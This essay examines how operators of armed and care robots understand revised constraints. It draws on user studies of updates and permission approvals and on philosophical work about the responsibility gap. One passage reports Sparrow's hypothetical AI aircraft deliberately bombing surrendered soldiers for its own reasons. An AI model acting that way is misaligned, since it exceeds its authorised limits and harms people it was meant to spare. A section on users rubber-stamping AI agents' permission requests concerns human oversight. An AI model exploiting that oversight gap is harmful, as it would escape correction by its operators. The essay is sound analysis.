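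The researchers tested whether the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions, and it did. This matters because an operator can't learn about a constraint that the software leaves out. But an experimenter already knows what the screens should contain, so the test couldn't measure whether operators would understand them. The published account also doesn't define a right decision for either mission, such as refusing to launch, and the test had no comparison group without the advisor.

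Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments to test whether advised users kept to the laws of war and the rules of engagement better than unadvised ones. They don't seem to have published any results, though they may have run the experiments. In the project's final report, from September 2009, Arkin describes the advisor as "prototyped and demonstrated" and doesn't mention a comparison of users. The project's website, Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, lists ten publications, none with a title that suggests such a comparison. In their 2012 overview, Arkin and colleagues refer readers to the 2009 publications for details of the advisor.

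### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An operator can see a change without understanding it, and can understand it without making a better decision. For the revised door rule, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | What it means for the nurse | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The nurse has looked at the change notice | Log which screens the nurse opens |
| Understanding | The nurse can explain the new response and the reason for it | Ask for an explanation in the nurse's own words |
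| Predicting | The nurse knows what the robot will do in a case the notice doesn't describe | Ask about new cases |
| Deciding | The nurse uses the robot after a sound revision and refuses after a dangerous one | Present both kinds of revision |

The 2009 experiment showed only that the change was visible. Siu and colleagues tested participants' predictions, which were poor on average. Even perfect prediction might not improve decisions. A nurse may know that the robot will start a session in an overheated room for a patient who doesn't mind about privacy, but still use it because somebody has approved the rule.

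People can also decide correctly without reading the explanation. If nine revisions in ten are sound, a nurse who accepts them all is right 90% of the time. A useful test therefore has to include harmful revisions. It also has to count how often people refuse sound ones, since a frightening notice could lead nurses to refuse every revision and leave patients without the robot.

Let $p$ be the share of revisions that are harmful, $h$ the share of harmful revisions that operators refuse, and $f$ the share of sound revisions that they refuse. If using a robot with a harmful revision costs $c_1$ and needlessly leaving a robot idle costs $c_2$, the average cost per revision is

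$$p(1-h)\,c_1 + (1-p)\,f\,c_2.$$

An explanation improves decisions if it lowers this cost. For an armed drone on a routine patrol, $c_1$ is probably far larger than $c_2$, so an explanation that makes operators more cautious may be worthwhile even if it causes some needless refusals. The balance is less clear for a care robot that reminds patients to eat.

### Accepting or rejecting an update

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) is the study that comes closest to testing how people decide about a revision. Its 280 online participants trained a software agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then chose a new version from a set the researchers had trained in advance, picking the one that best matched the corrections. Most participants could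 then adopt the new version or keep the old one. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

Three groups watched the old and new versions of the agent side by side before choosing between them. One group watched them on the board where participants had given their corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group read only that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update for them.

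| Measure | Same board | Board with the biggest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the update made the agent worse overall | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Correct choices for the original board when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Average satisfaction with the explanation, out of 7 | 4.98 | 4.90 |

People who saw the same board accepted 58% of harmful updates, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, while people who saw the board with the biggest difference accepted 27%. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied, so asking operators whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it works.

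The obvious way to explain a revision after an incident is to replay the incident under the new rule, which is much like showing the same board. A nurse who saw the robot ask about the door in an overheated room would probably approve, but the replay wouldn't show that the revision also removed the exception for patients in physical discomfort. A second demonstration, with a patient in pain, would show this. Solomon and colleagues also recommend combining the two kinds of demonstration.

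The second demonstration would be harder to choose for a care robot. Every outcome in the game had a score, so software could find the board with the biggest difference in score. A rehabilitation centre can list the situations in which the robot's response has changed, but someone has to judge which matter most.

At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a final round for a bonus, which is similar to deciding whether to deploy a robot. In the group that saw the boards with the biggest differences, participants who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups didn't show this pattern, so these demonstrations may have helped people judge when to rely on the agent. This group also chose the agent most often, but the difference from the same-board and control groups was not statistically significant.

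This is encouraging for contrastive explanations, with some reservations. The participants watched demonstrations of a learned behaviour rather than reading rules. They were not experts, and nobody could get hurt. They had also trained the agent themselves, which may have led them to expect each update to help. An operator reading somebody else's revision might be more sceptical, or might trust the people who approved it even more.

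### When an improvement breaks expectations

A good revision can also lead to bad decisions if the operator keeps relying on the old behaviour. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts those predictions.

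The researchers tested this with online workers who had to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer for each one. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for doing so. The assistant was right 80% of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as getting all blue squares wrong. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

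Some arithmetic shows how much damage such an update can do. In 100 objects, a worker who has learned the pattern accepts the 80 correct recommendations and earns $3.20. Suppose that all 15 mistakes of the updated assistant concern objects the worker has learned to trust. A worker who doesn't notice still accepts 80 recommendations, but now 65 are right and 15 are wrong, which gives

$$65 \times 4 - 15 \times 16 = 20 \text{ cents}.$$

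If the 15 mistakes are all among the 20 the assistant made before, the same worker still earns $3.20, and could earn $3.40 after learning the new pattern. Likewise, in the experiment, updates that introduced new kinds of mistakes lowered performance below that of workers who had no update, while updates without new mistakes improved it.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it preserves every correct answer that the user relies on. The definition carries over to constraints. Write $m(s)$ if the operator trusts the robot in situation $s$, and $A(s, r)$ if $r$ is an appropriate response there. With $R$ for the old responses and $R'$ for the new ones, a revision is compatible when

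$$\forall s:\ [m(s) \wedge A(s, R(s))] \Rightarrow A(s, R'(s)).$$

The door revision fails this test for a nurse who relied on the robot to respond to physical discomfort at the start of a session. Such changes should come first in a notice, because a nurse who misses them will leave a patient without help. Missing the new question about the door is less serious, since the nurse will only be surprised when the robot asks it.

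When the researchers retrained a simple model that predicts hospital deaths, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, it became more accurate overall but got only 40% of the old version's correct answers right. An update to a robot's perception software could similarly cause many errors in cases the old version handled correctly.

The experiment shows why operators need to know about changes, but it can't show how much a briefing would help because it compared kinds of updates, not ways of explaining them. The workers also learned the result of every choice, so they could discover the new pattern by trial and error, but an operator who discovers a changed prohibition that way may do so because someone has died.

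### Accepting without reading

Explanations can't help operators who don't read them. Evidence that people approve requests without reading them comes from Claude Code, an AI programming assistant that can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

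A controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue seems to make the problem worse, but most people approved the command even early in a session.

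Users respond differently when the assistant proposes a plan for a whole task, rejecting it 39% of the time. They may pay more attention to a single proposal than to many small ones. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they are better at noticing danger.

The responsibility advisor appears before the mission, as a plan does, but presents constraints one at a time with a box to click, like a series of permission requests. An operator with twelve obligations to accept would have to click twelve times before seeing the one prohibition that has changed. A single page with the changes at the top would probably hold the operator's attention better.

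Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review such requests badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own at risk. An officer who must sign for a lethal mission has a much stronger reason to read what they are signing. The decline during a session is still a concern for any robot that needs frequent authorisation, although people may regain their attention between requests that are a shift apart.

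### Trusting the machine too much, or ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to a computer's judgement. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes two kinds of mistake that this bias causes. People make commission errors when they follow a recommendation despite evidence against it, and omission errors when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

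In a briefing before a mission, an operator might accept a revision because the advisor displays it as approved, even though it looks wrong. That would be a commission error. The operator might also make an omission error after an update to the perception software, by taking an empty list of changed constraints as proof that the robot will behave as before.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people deferred strongly to a robot. Alan Wagner, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the 2009 paper on the responsibility advisor. In the first of the 2024 paper's two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They briefly saw a series of images with symbols for enemies or civilians, then had to recall which symbol had gone with one of the images. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer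 at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time and reversed the decision about firing 61.9% of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants were more likely to change their minds if they had been less confident or thought the robot was intelligent. Those who had first identified the target as civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had identified an enemy, which suggests that participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

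Dobos and colleagues found no such deference when they tested 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. The cadets watched video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. With a sample this small, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

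The researchers suggest that the cadets may have ignored the labels because they had been warned about mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, since a similar warning didn't stop people from following Holbrook and colleagues' robot. A more likely reason is that the cadets could check the video, while the participants in the drone simulation had only an uncertain memory. The experiments differed in other ways, including who took part and whether the advice came from a talking robot or a label on a screen.

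If this explanation is right, briefings may do little to improve operators' decisions. An operator who reads about a revision before a mission can't yet see how the robot will behave, and so has little to check the advisor's account against. Demonstrations and rehearsals should help, because they let operators judge some of the behaviour for themselves.

People's reported trust in a machine may not reliably show how much they defer to it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors in military dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a robot could give moral advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant who had the robot advisor reported following it blindly. But people who defer to a machine may not realise it, so researchers also need to measure what participants do when the advice is wrong.

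### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies asked trained operators to read a revised constraint and decide whether to send a robot on a mission. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving nurses or officers a series of simulated missions, each with a revision to the robot's constraints. Some revisions would be sound, and others would contain a fault that reviewers had found earlier. One group would see only the new text, and another would also see examples of the old and new behaviour. Participants in both groups could accept each revision or refuse to deploy the robot.

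The researchers should record all four outcomes for each revision to find out where explanations fail. If operators predict the faulty behaviour but deploy the robot anyway, a clearer notice won't help much. They may need more authority to refuse deployment, or a way to continue the work without the robot.

Suppose the examples raised the share of harmful revisions that operators refuse from 42% to 73%, about the difference that Solomon and colleagues found. If each person reviewed one harmful revision, a study would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the 5% significance level. Dobos and colleagues recruited roughly that many cadets. An effect half as large would require more than 170 people in each group.

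A single session would show only how people respond when the notices are new to them. The researchers should therefore repeat the test after several months of routine use, when most notices have been harmless and operators may have formed a habit of clicking "accept".

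## Does informed acceptance make the operator responsible?

An operator who clicks "accept" out of habit still signs for the mission. If the robot then kills the wrong people, investigators will probably find that operator's name first, on the last screen of the responsibility advisor. Whether the signature makes the operator responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means. People deserve moral blame if they did something wrong and have no good excuse. Legal liability means that a court can impose consequences on them, such as compensation or prison, and some forms of it don't require moral fault. People can also have a duty to answer, meaning they owe those harmed an account of what they did and why. An operator may owe such an account without deserving blame.

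### What the operator accepts

The 2009 paper by Arkin and colleagues was partly a reply to *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), which argues that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues thought they could solve this problem by making the assignment of responsibility explicit at every step, although they called it naive to expect the advisor to settle every case. Their design assigns responsibility at four levels:

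1. Someone authorises the robot for a particular mission.
2. Anyone who overrides the governor accepts responsibility for doing so.
3. The author of the rules of engagement and the person who translates them into machine-readable form both answer for the constraint set.
4. Someone verifies that only military personnel are in charge, because civilians have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

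The operator is not meant to bear all the responsibility, but the paper describes the operator's share in two ways. In the design, operators accept responsibility for their "role in committing the system to the battlefield", which covers the decision to send the robot. In the prototype, they type their name to accept responsibility "for the conduct of the mission", which could cover anything the robot does, including harm from a mistake that somebody else made in the constraints.

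### A badly translated rule

Suppose a strike damages a clinic, and commanders respond with a new standing prohibition: "No attacks near schools and clinics." The engineer who translates it keeps the "and". Let $T$ mean that the robot has identified a target, $S$ that the target is near a school and $C$ that it is near a clinic. The commanders wanted the first of these conditions, and the robot has the second:

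$$T \wedge (S \vee C) \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \wedge S \wedge C.$$

| Near a school? | Near a clinic? | What the operator expects of the prohibition | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Blocks the attack | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Blocks the attack | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Blocks the attack | Blocks the attack |

The responsibility advisor shows the new prohibition in plain words and explains that it was added after the damage to the clinic. The operator understands this, accepts the change and launches the robot. The robot finds an important enemy vehicle beside a clinic, with no school nearby. An obligation authorises the attack and the strike passes the proportionality test, so the robot fires and kills three patients.

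The explanation clearly described the rule the commanders wanted, but the robot had a different rule. Nobody explained the actual change to the operator, so the second premise of the 2009 argument fails. The advisor would have had to show behaviour generated from the logical form, such as the robot's response to a simulated target beside a clinic, because better writing would not have fixed the problem.

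The operator knew what the description said and why the commanders had added it. They may also have known that mistakes of this kind happen. Arkin and colleagues point out that badly worded or badly conveyed rules of engagement have often contributed to unnecessary deaths of soldiers and to violations of the laws of war. But the operator could have known that rules can be faulty without knowing that this one was.

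It is harder to say what the operator could have known. If the advisor had displayed the logical form, a careful reader might have spotted the error, though people in Siu and colleagues' experiment were poor at predicting behaviour from formulas. Rehearsing the mission would have been more useful. The prototype lets operators do this in simulation, and one run with a target near a clinic would have exposed the fault. Whether the operator was negligent in not rehearsing depends on whether it was part of the job and whether there was time. The people who checked the revision had a much easier task, since three conditions give only eight combinations to test.

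The operator could have refused the mission, but the notice announced a new protection for civilians, so refusing would have seemed unreasonable. The operator could not have corrected the rule alone, because changing a standing constraint takes two authorised people. Once the robot was in the air, the operator could have pressed the stop button, but only if they noticed both the clinic and the coming attack in time.

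On these facts the operator doesn't deserve blame for the deaths. But an operator who watched the simulated robot fire beside a clinic and launched the mission anyway would be at fault, however reassuring the notice was.

### Sparrow's objection

Sparrow has a different kind of case in mind. An aircraft under the control of a sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders, and then considers who could fairly take the blame:

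- The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. A machine that learns from experience may make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
- The commanding officer's orders influence the machine but don't determine what it does, so punishing the officer means punishing someone for a decision they did not control.
- The machine can't suffer, so nothing that people do to it would count as punishment.

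Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe the enemy at least this much respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. On this view, it is unethical to use weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to deserve punishment themselves.

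The robot at the clinic, by contrast, applied its rules exactly and chose none of its own ends. Sparrow concedes that less autonomous weapons are comparable to long-range artillery, where whoever decides to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. By the same reasoning, the people who launched the robot would be responsible for what it did at the clinic.

But the comparison with artillery is weak here. Gunners know roughly how far shells stray, so they can aim well away from a clinic. The operator believed the robot would spare clinics, so might have been less watchful near one. Shells also stray by chance, while a mistranslated rule fails every time the same conditions arise. Sparrow's other example, a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe, is closer. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer's information is wrong, but leaves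 the question open.

More helpfully, Sparrow writes that if the manufacturer has made clear that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. So if the engineers had warned that nobody had tested the new prohibition, the commander who approved the mission and the operator who accepted it would share the blame. A general notice that any constraint may contain errors shouldn't have this effect, or engineers could pass on responsibility for all their mistakes by issuing one.

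Arkin and colleagues replied to Sparrow that a robot can carry a built-in ethical code, and that armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles, that most people don't consider unethical. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, answer that this doesn't address Sparrow's argument, because a robot whose constraints limit its choices is no longer the kind he was worried about. They are right about the philosophical argument. But for someone deciding whether to use a robot, avoiding Sparrow's problem is nearly as good as solving it, and explicit constraints seem to avoid it. The clinic case shows that a robot with no freedom to choose its own ends can still cause harm that is hard to blame on the person who sent it.

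### Signing a blank check

Champagne and Tonkens answer Sparrow by proposing that a person of high rank, such as a president or general, could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous robots do in war, even with no other causal link to those acts. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The person must agree freely, knowing that the robots make their own decisions. Agreeing would be a condition of holding the office, and the holder would get any praise as well as the blame. The closest existing practice is that of a ship's captain, who takes the blame for officers' actions as part of the job.

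The proposal has practical appeal because someone who expects to be punished for a robot's crimes will want to check the robot thoroughly. Champagne and Tonkens conclude that if nobody is willing to sign, nobody should deploy the robots. They don't endorse using the robots even if someone does sign.

Signing the advisor's last screen is like signing a blank check, but the signer is usually someone much less powerful. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that frontline soldiers could formally state that they are unwilling to use the robots and accept part of the responsibility. Anyone who forces another person to sign takes on that person's responsibility. An operator who would damage their career by refusing is somewhere between signing freely and being forced to sign.

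A more basic objection is that blame implies fault. A signature from that morning can't put the operator at fault if they did nothing wrong at the clinic, and if they did do something wrong, they deserve blame whether or not they signed. The same objection applies to punishment, because it normally expresses blame. Champagne and Tonkens would reply that people can create a relation simply by agreeing to it. This seems right for costs, since a guarantor can agree to repay somebody else's debt, but it is much less plausible for guilt.

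A blank check also doesn't fit well with the 2009 claim, which is about an informed decision, because the operator at the clinic was misinformed about the rule that mattered. A patient who consents to an operation accepts its known risks, but not a different operation. If the signature covered the different operation too, the explanation beforehand wouldn't matter, and every screen of the responsibility advisor before the last would be unnecessary.

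Signing can still change what an operator is to blame for, by adding duties. If acceptance included a promise to rehearse every changed constraint, an operator who skipped the rehearsal would be to blame for breaking that promise.

### The duty to answer

The people at the clinic are owed an explanation even if nobody was at fault. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person must answer for a harm, whether or not they were at fault, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The main example, which Kiener takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. A driver who called it bad luck and walked away would disrespect the child's family. The family can demand an explanation even if the driver avoids blame by showing that they took proper care. The explanation may be short, saying only that the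 driver took care, failed anyway and could not have prevented the accident.

Kiener applies this to harm with several causes. In one example, a self-driving car crashes because its software speeds up when fog briefly clears and its owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so the engineer and the owner both contributed to it and must answer for it. Kiener concludes that artificial intelligence creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility.

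The clinic has the same structure, and the governor's two-part test makes the causes easy to identify. A correct prohibition would have blocked the attack, so the translator's mistake was necessary for it. The robot fires only if an obligation applies, so the order to attack was necessary too, as was the operator's launch. All of these people had a duty to guard against civilian deaths. In Kiener's terms they must all answer, but fair blame depends on further facts:

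| Person | When blame would be fair | What they could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the prohibition | They knew that the wording was ambiguous | What the rule was meant to protect |
| Translator | They skipped the usual checks | How "schools and clinics" became a single joint condition |
| The two people who approved the change | They approved it without seeing any test results | What evidence they relied on |
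| Commander | They knew that nobody had tested the revision | Why the mission and its targets were justified |
| Operator | They saw signs of the fault or skipped a required rehearsal | What they expected the robot to do and whether they could have stopped it |

Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this kind of responsibility, and offers it only as the best explanation of our reactions to such cases. On a more standard view, people answer only for what reflects their own judgement, so the unlucky driver would have nothing to answer for. But the operator at the clinic made a judgement in deciding to launch a robot that kills people, and it seems reasonable to expect them to explain it.

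Abundance also has a drawback. Six people may each give the families a small part of the story and point to the other five. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first. At the clinic, that would probably mean the translator and the people who approved the change, since they know most about the mistake, but military secrecy could prevent them from explaining anything. The automatic report that follows an override would not help either, because nobody overrode the governor here.

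People may also be able to choose to take on a duty to answer. A book by Kiener (2025) develops the idea that taking responsibility could be a normative power, an ability to change what one owes to others by an act such as promising. The head of the programme that trained the translator might use this power after the strike by promising the families a full account. This avoids the main difficulty with the blank check, because promising an explanation doesn't require anyone to be guilty.

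### Acceptance and control

Sparrow and Matthias both tie fair blame to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) examine the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal operations, and so morally responsible for them. They propose two conditions for such control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. Tracing requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands both the system and their own responsibility for its effects.

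The strike on the clinic fails the first condition. The commanders had a good reason to protect clinics and wrote a rule to do so, but the robot's behaviour did not respond to that reason. The tracing condition is only partly met. Investigators could trace the strike back to several people, but none of them understood what the robot would do beside a clinic. The operator controlled whether the mission took place, but no one had meaningful control over how the robot treated clinics.

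On this account, control can be lost even when every signature is in place. The remedy is to make sure the logical form of each constraint matches the intention behind it, which operators can rarely do themselves.

Matthias raised this problem for Arkin's governor in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. He asked who had ever read, checked and approved the program code, and who guarantees that the machine's behaviour matches its rules. The interview also discusses two of the Kosovo rules of engagement that Arkin had quoted. One protects civilians and civilian objects. The other makes hostile aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets, which Matthias reads as including airliners. The governor can resolve this particular conflict, because a prohibition always defeats an obligation. But it will spare an airliner only if the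 translator wrote a prohibition that covers airliners and the robot can recognise the aircraft as one.

Matthias (2011) makes a related criticism in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, calling the comparison with a steam engine's governor dangerously misleading. An engine's owner wants the governor to work, but the designers and operators of an armed robot have conflicting interests, since a rule that protects civilians may also keep them from winning. Matthias adds that robot ethics of this kind leaves out conscience and dissent, and removes decisions about the battlefield from public scrutiny.

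Matthias said in the interview that the whole program should be open to the public and that independent people should design its ethical parts. Outside readers might well have caught the faulty "and". But if the exact conditions were published, enemy fighters would know where to park, so armed forces are unlikely to agree. Independent reviewers with security clearance would be a compromise, although the people the robot might harm would still have to trust them.

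### Why operators may get the blame anyway

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator.

The Georgia Tech design records the operator's name, training date and typed acceptance. None of the seven fields in the constraint record contains the name of the person who wrote the logical form, even though Arkin and colleagues require the developer to assume responsibility for each constraint before anyone uses it in the field. After the strike, investigators would have a signature from the person who knew least about the mistake and might have to search for the person who made it.

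Legal rules can have a similar effect. Champagne and Tonkens write that the US military certifies its equipment as fit for service, which leaves the operator, not the manufacturer, solely responsible. Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, in *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, discuss vicarious liability, in which one person is liable for what another does. For an armed robot, the liable person would be the closest one in the chain of command who decided on and authorised its deployment. They see an advantage in not having to investigate the whole chain of causes. At the clinic this would be a disadvantage, because the investigation would uncover the mistranslation. Until somebody corrects it, the next operator will launch a robot with the same fault.

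An individual operator might have a defence in criminal law. Arkin and colleagues quote a military principle that acting under orders is a defence unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense would have known. They discuss it in relation to robots that refuse orders, but it would also seem to help an operator whose orders came with a rule protecting clinics. Compensation is easier to separate from guilt, because insurance could pay victims without a finding of fault. In the interview with Reisener and Lehr, Matthias suggested that autonomous machines could carry insurance, paid for out of the value they produce. The example was a self-driving car, and an army would need a different source of money. Compensation also wouldn't explain to a family why a robot fired on a clinic.

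Some recent work puts more of the responsibility on institutions. A chapter titled *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent institutional choices and is not inherent in the technology. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that many armed forces are combining people and machines in teams instead of replacing soldiers with a single autonomous weapon. It calls for changes to the accountability framework, partly to stop responsibility from falling on the wrong person.

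The clinic case partly supports the institutional view, since people chose not to require a test of eight combinations and to use a record with no space for the translator's name. But even a careful institution will occasionally miss a fault. Its members would then owe the families an explanation without deserving blame, which is sad but not obviously unjust.

A nurse in the rehabilitation centre is in a different position from a drone operator. Suppose the nurse has read a notice saying that the robot alerts staff when a patient at risk of low blood sugar isn't ready for a meal. The rule as written triggers an alert only for patients in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake gets a reminder instead and then collapses. The nurse isn't to blame for the misleading notice. But nurses have a duty to look after their patients with or without a robot, and one who had stopped checking on a patient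 known to be at risk might deserve some blame. How much would depend on whether the centre had told staff to rely on the robot, and whether it had cut the number of nurses when the robot arrived.

In both settings, the final screen could ask operators to sign only for what they can know and do. A drone operator might confirm that they have read the changes, completed the required rehearsal and seen no sign of a fault, and that they will stop the robot if they see one. The same screen could list the people who wrote, translated and approved each change. An operator with doubts would then know whom to call before launch, and investigators could question those people as well as the operator.
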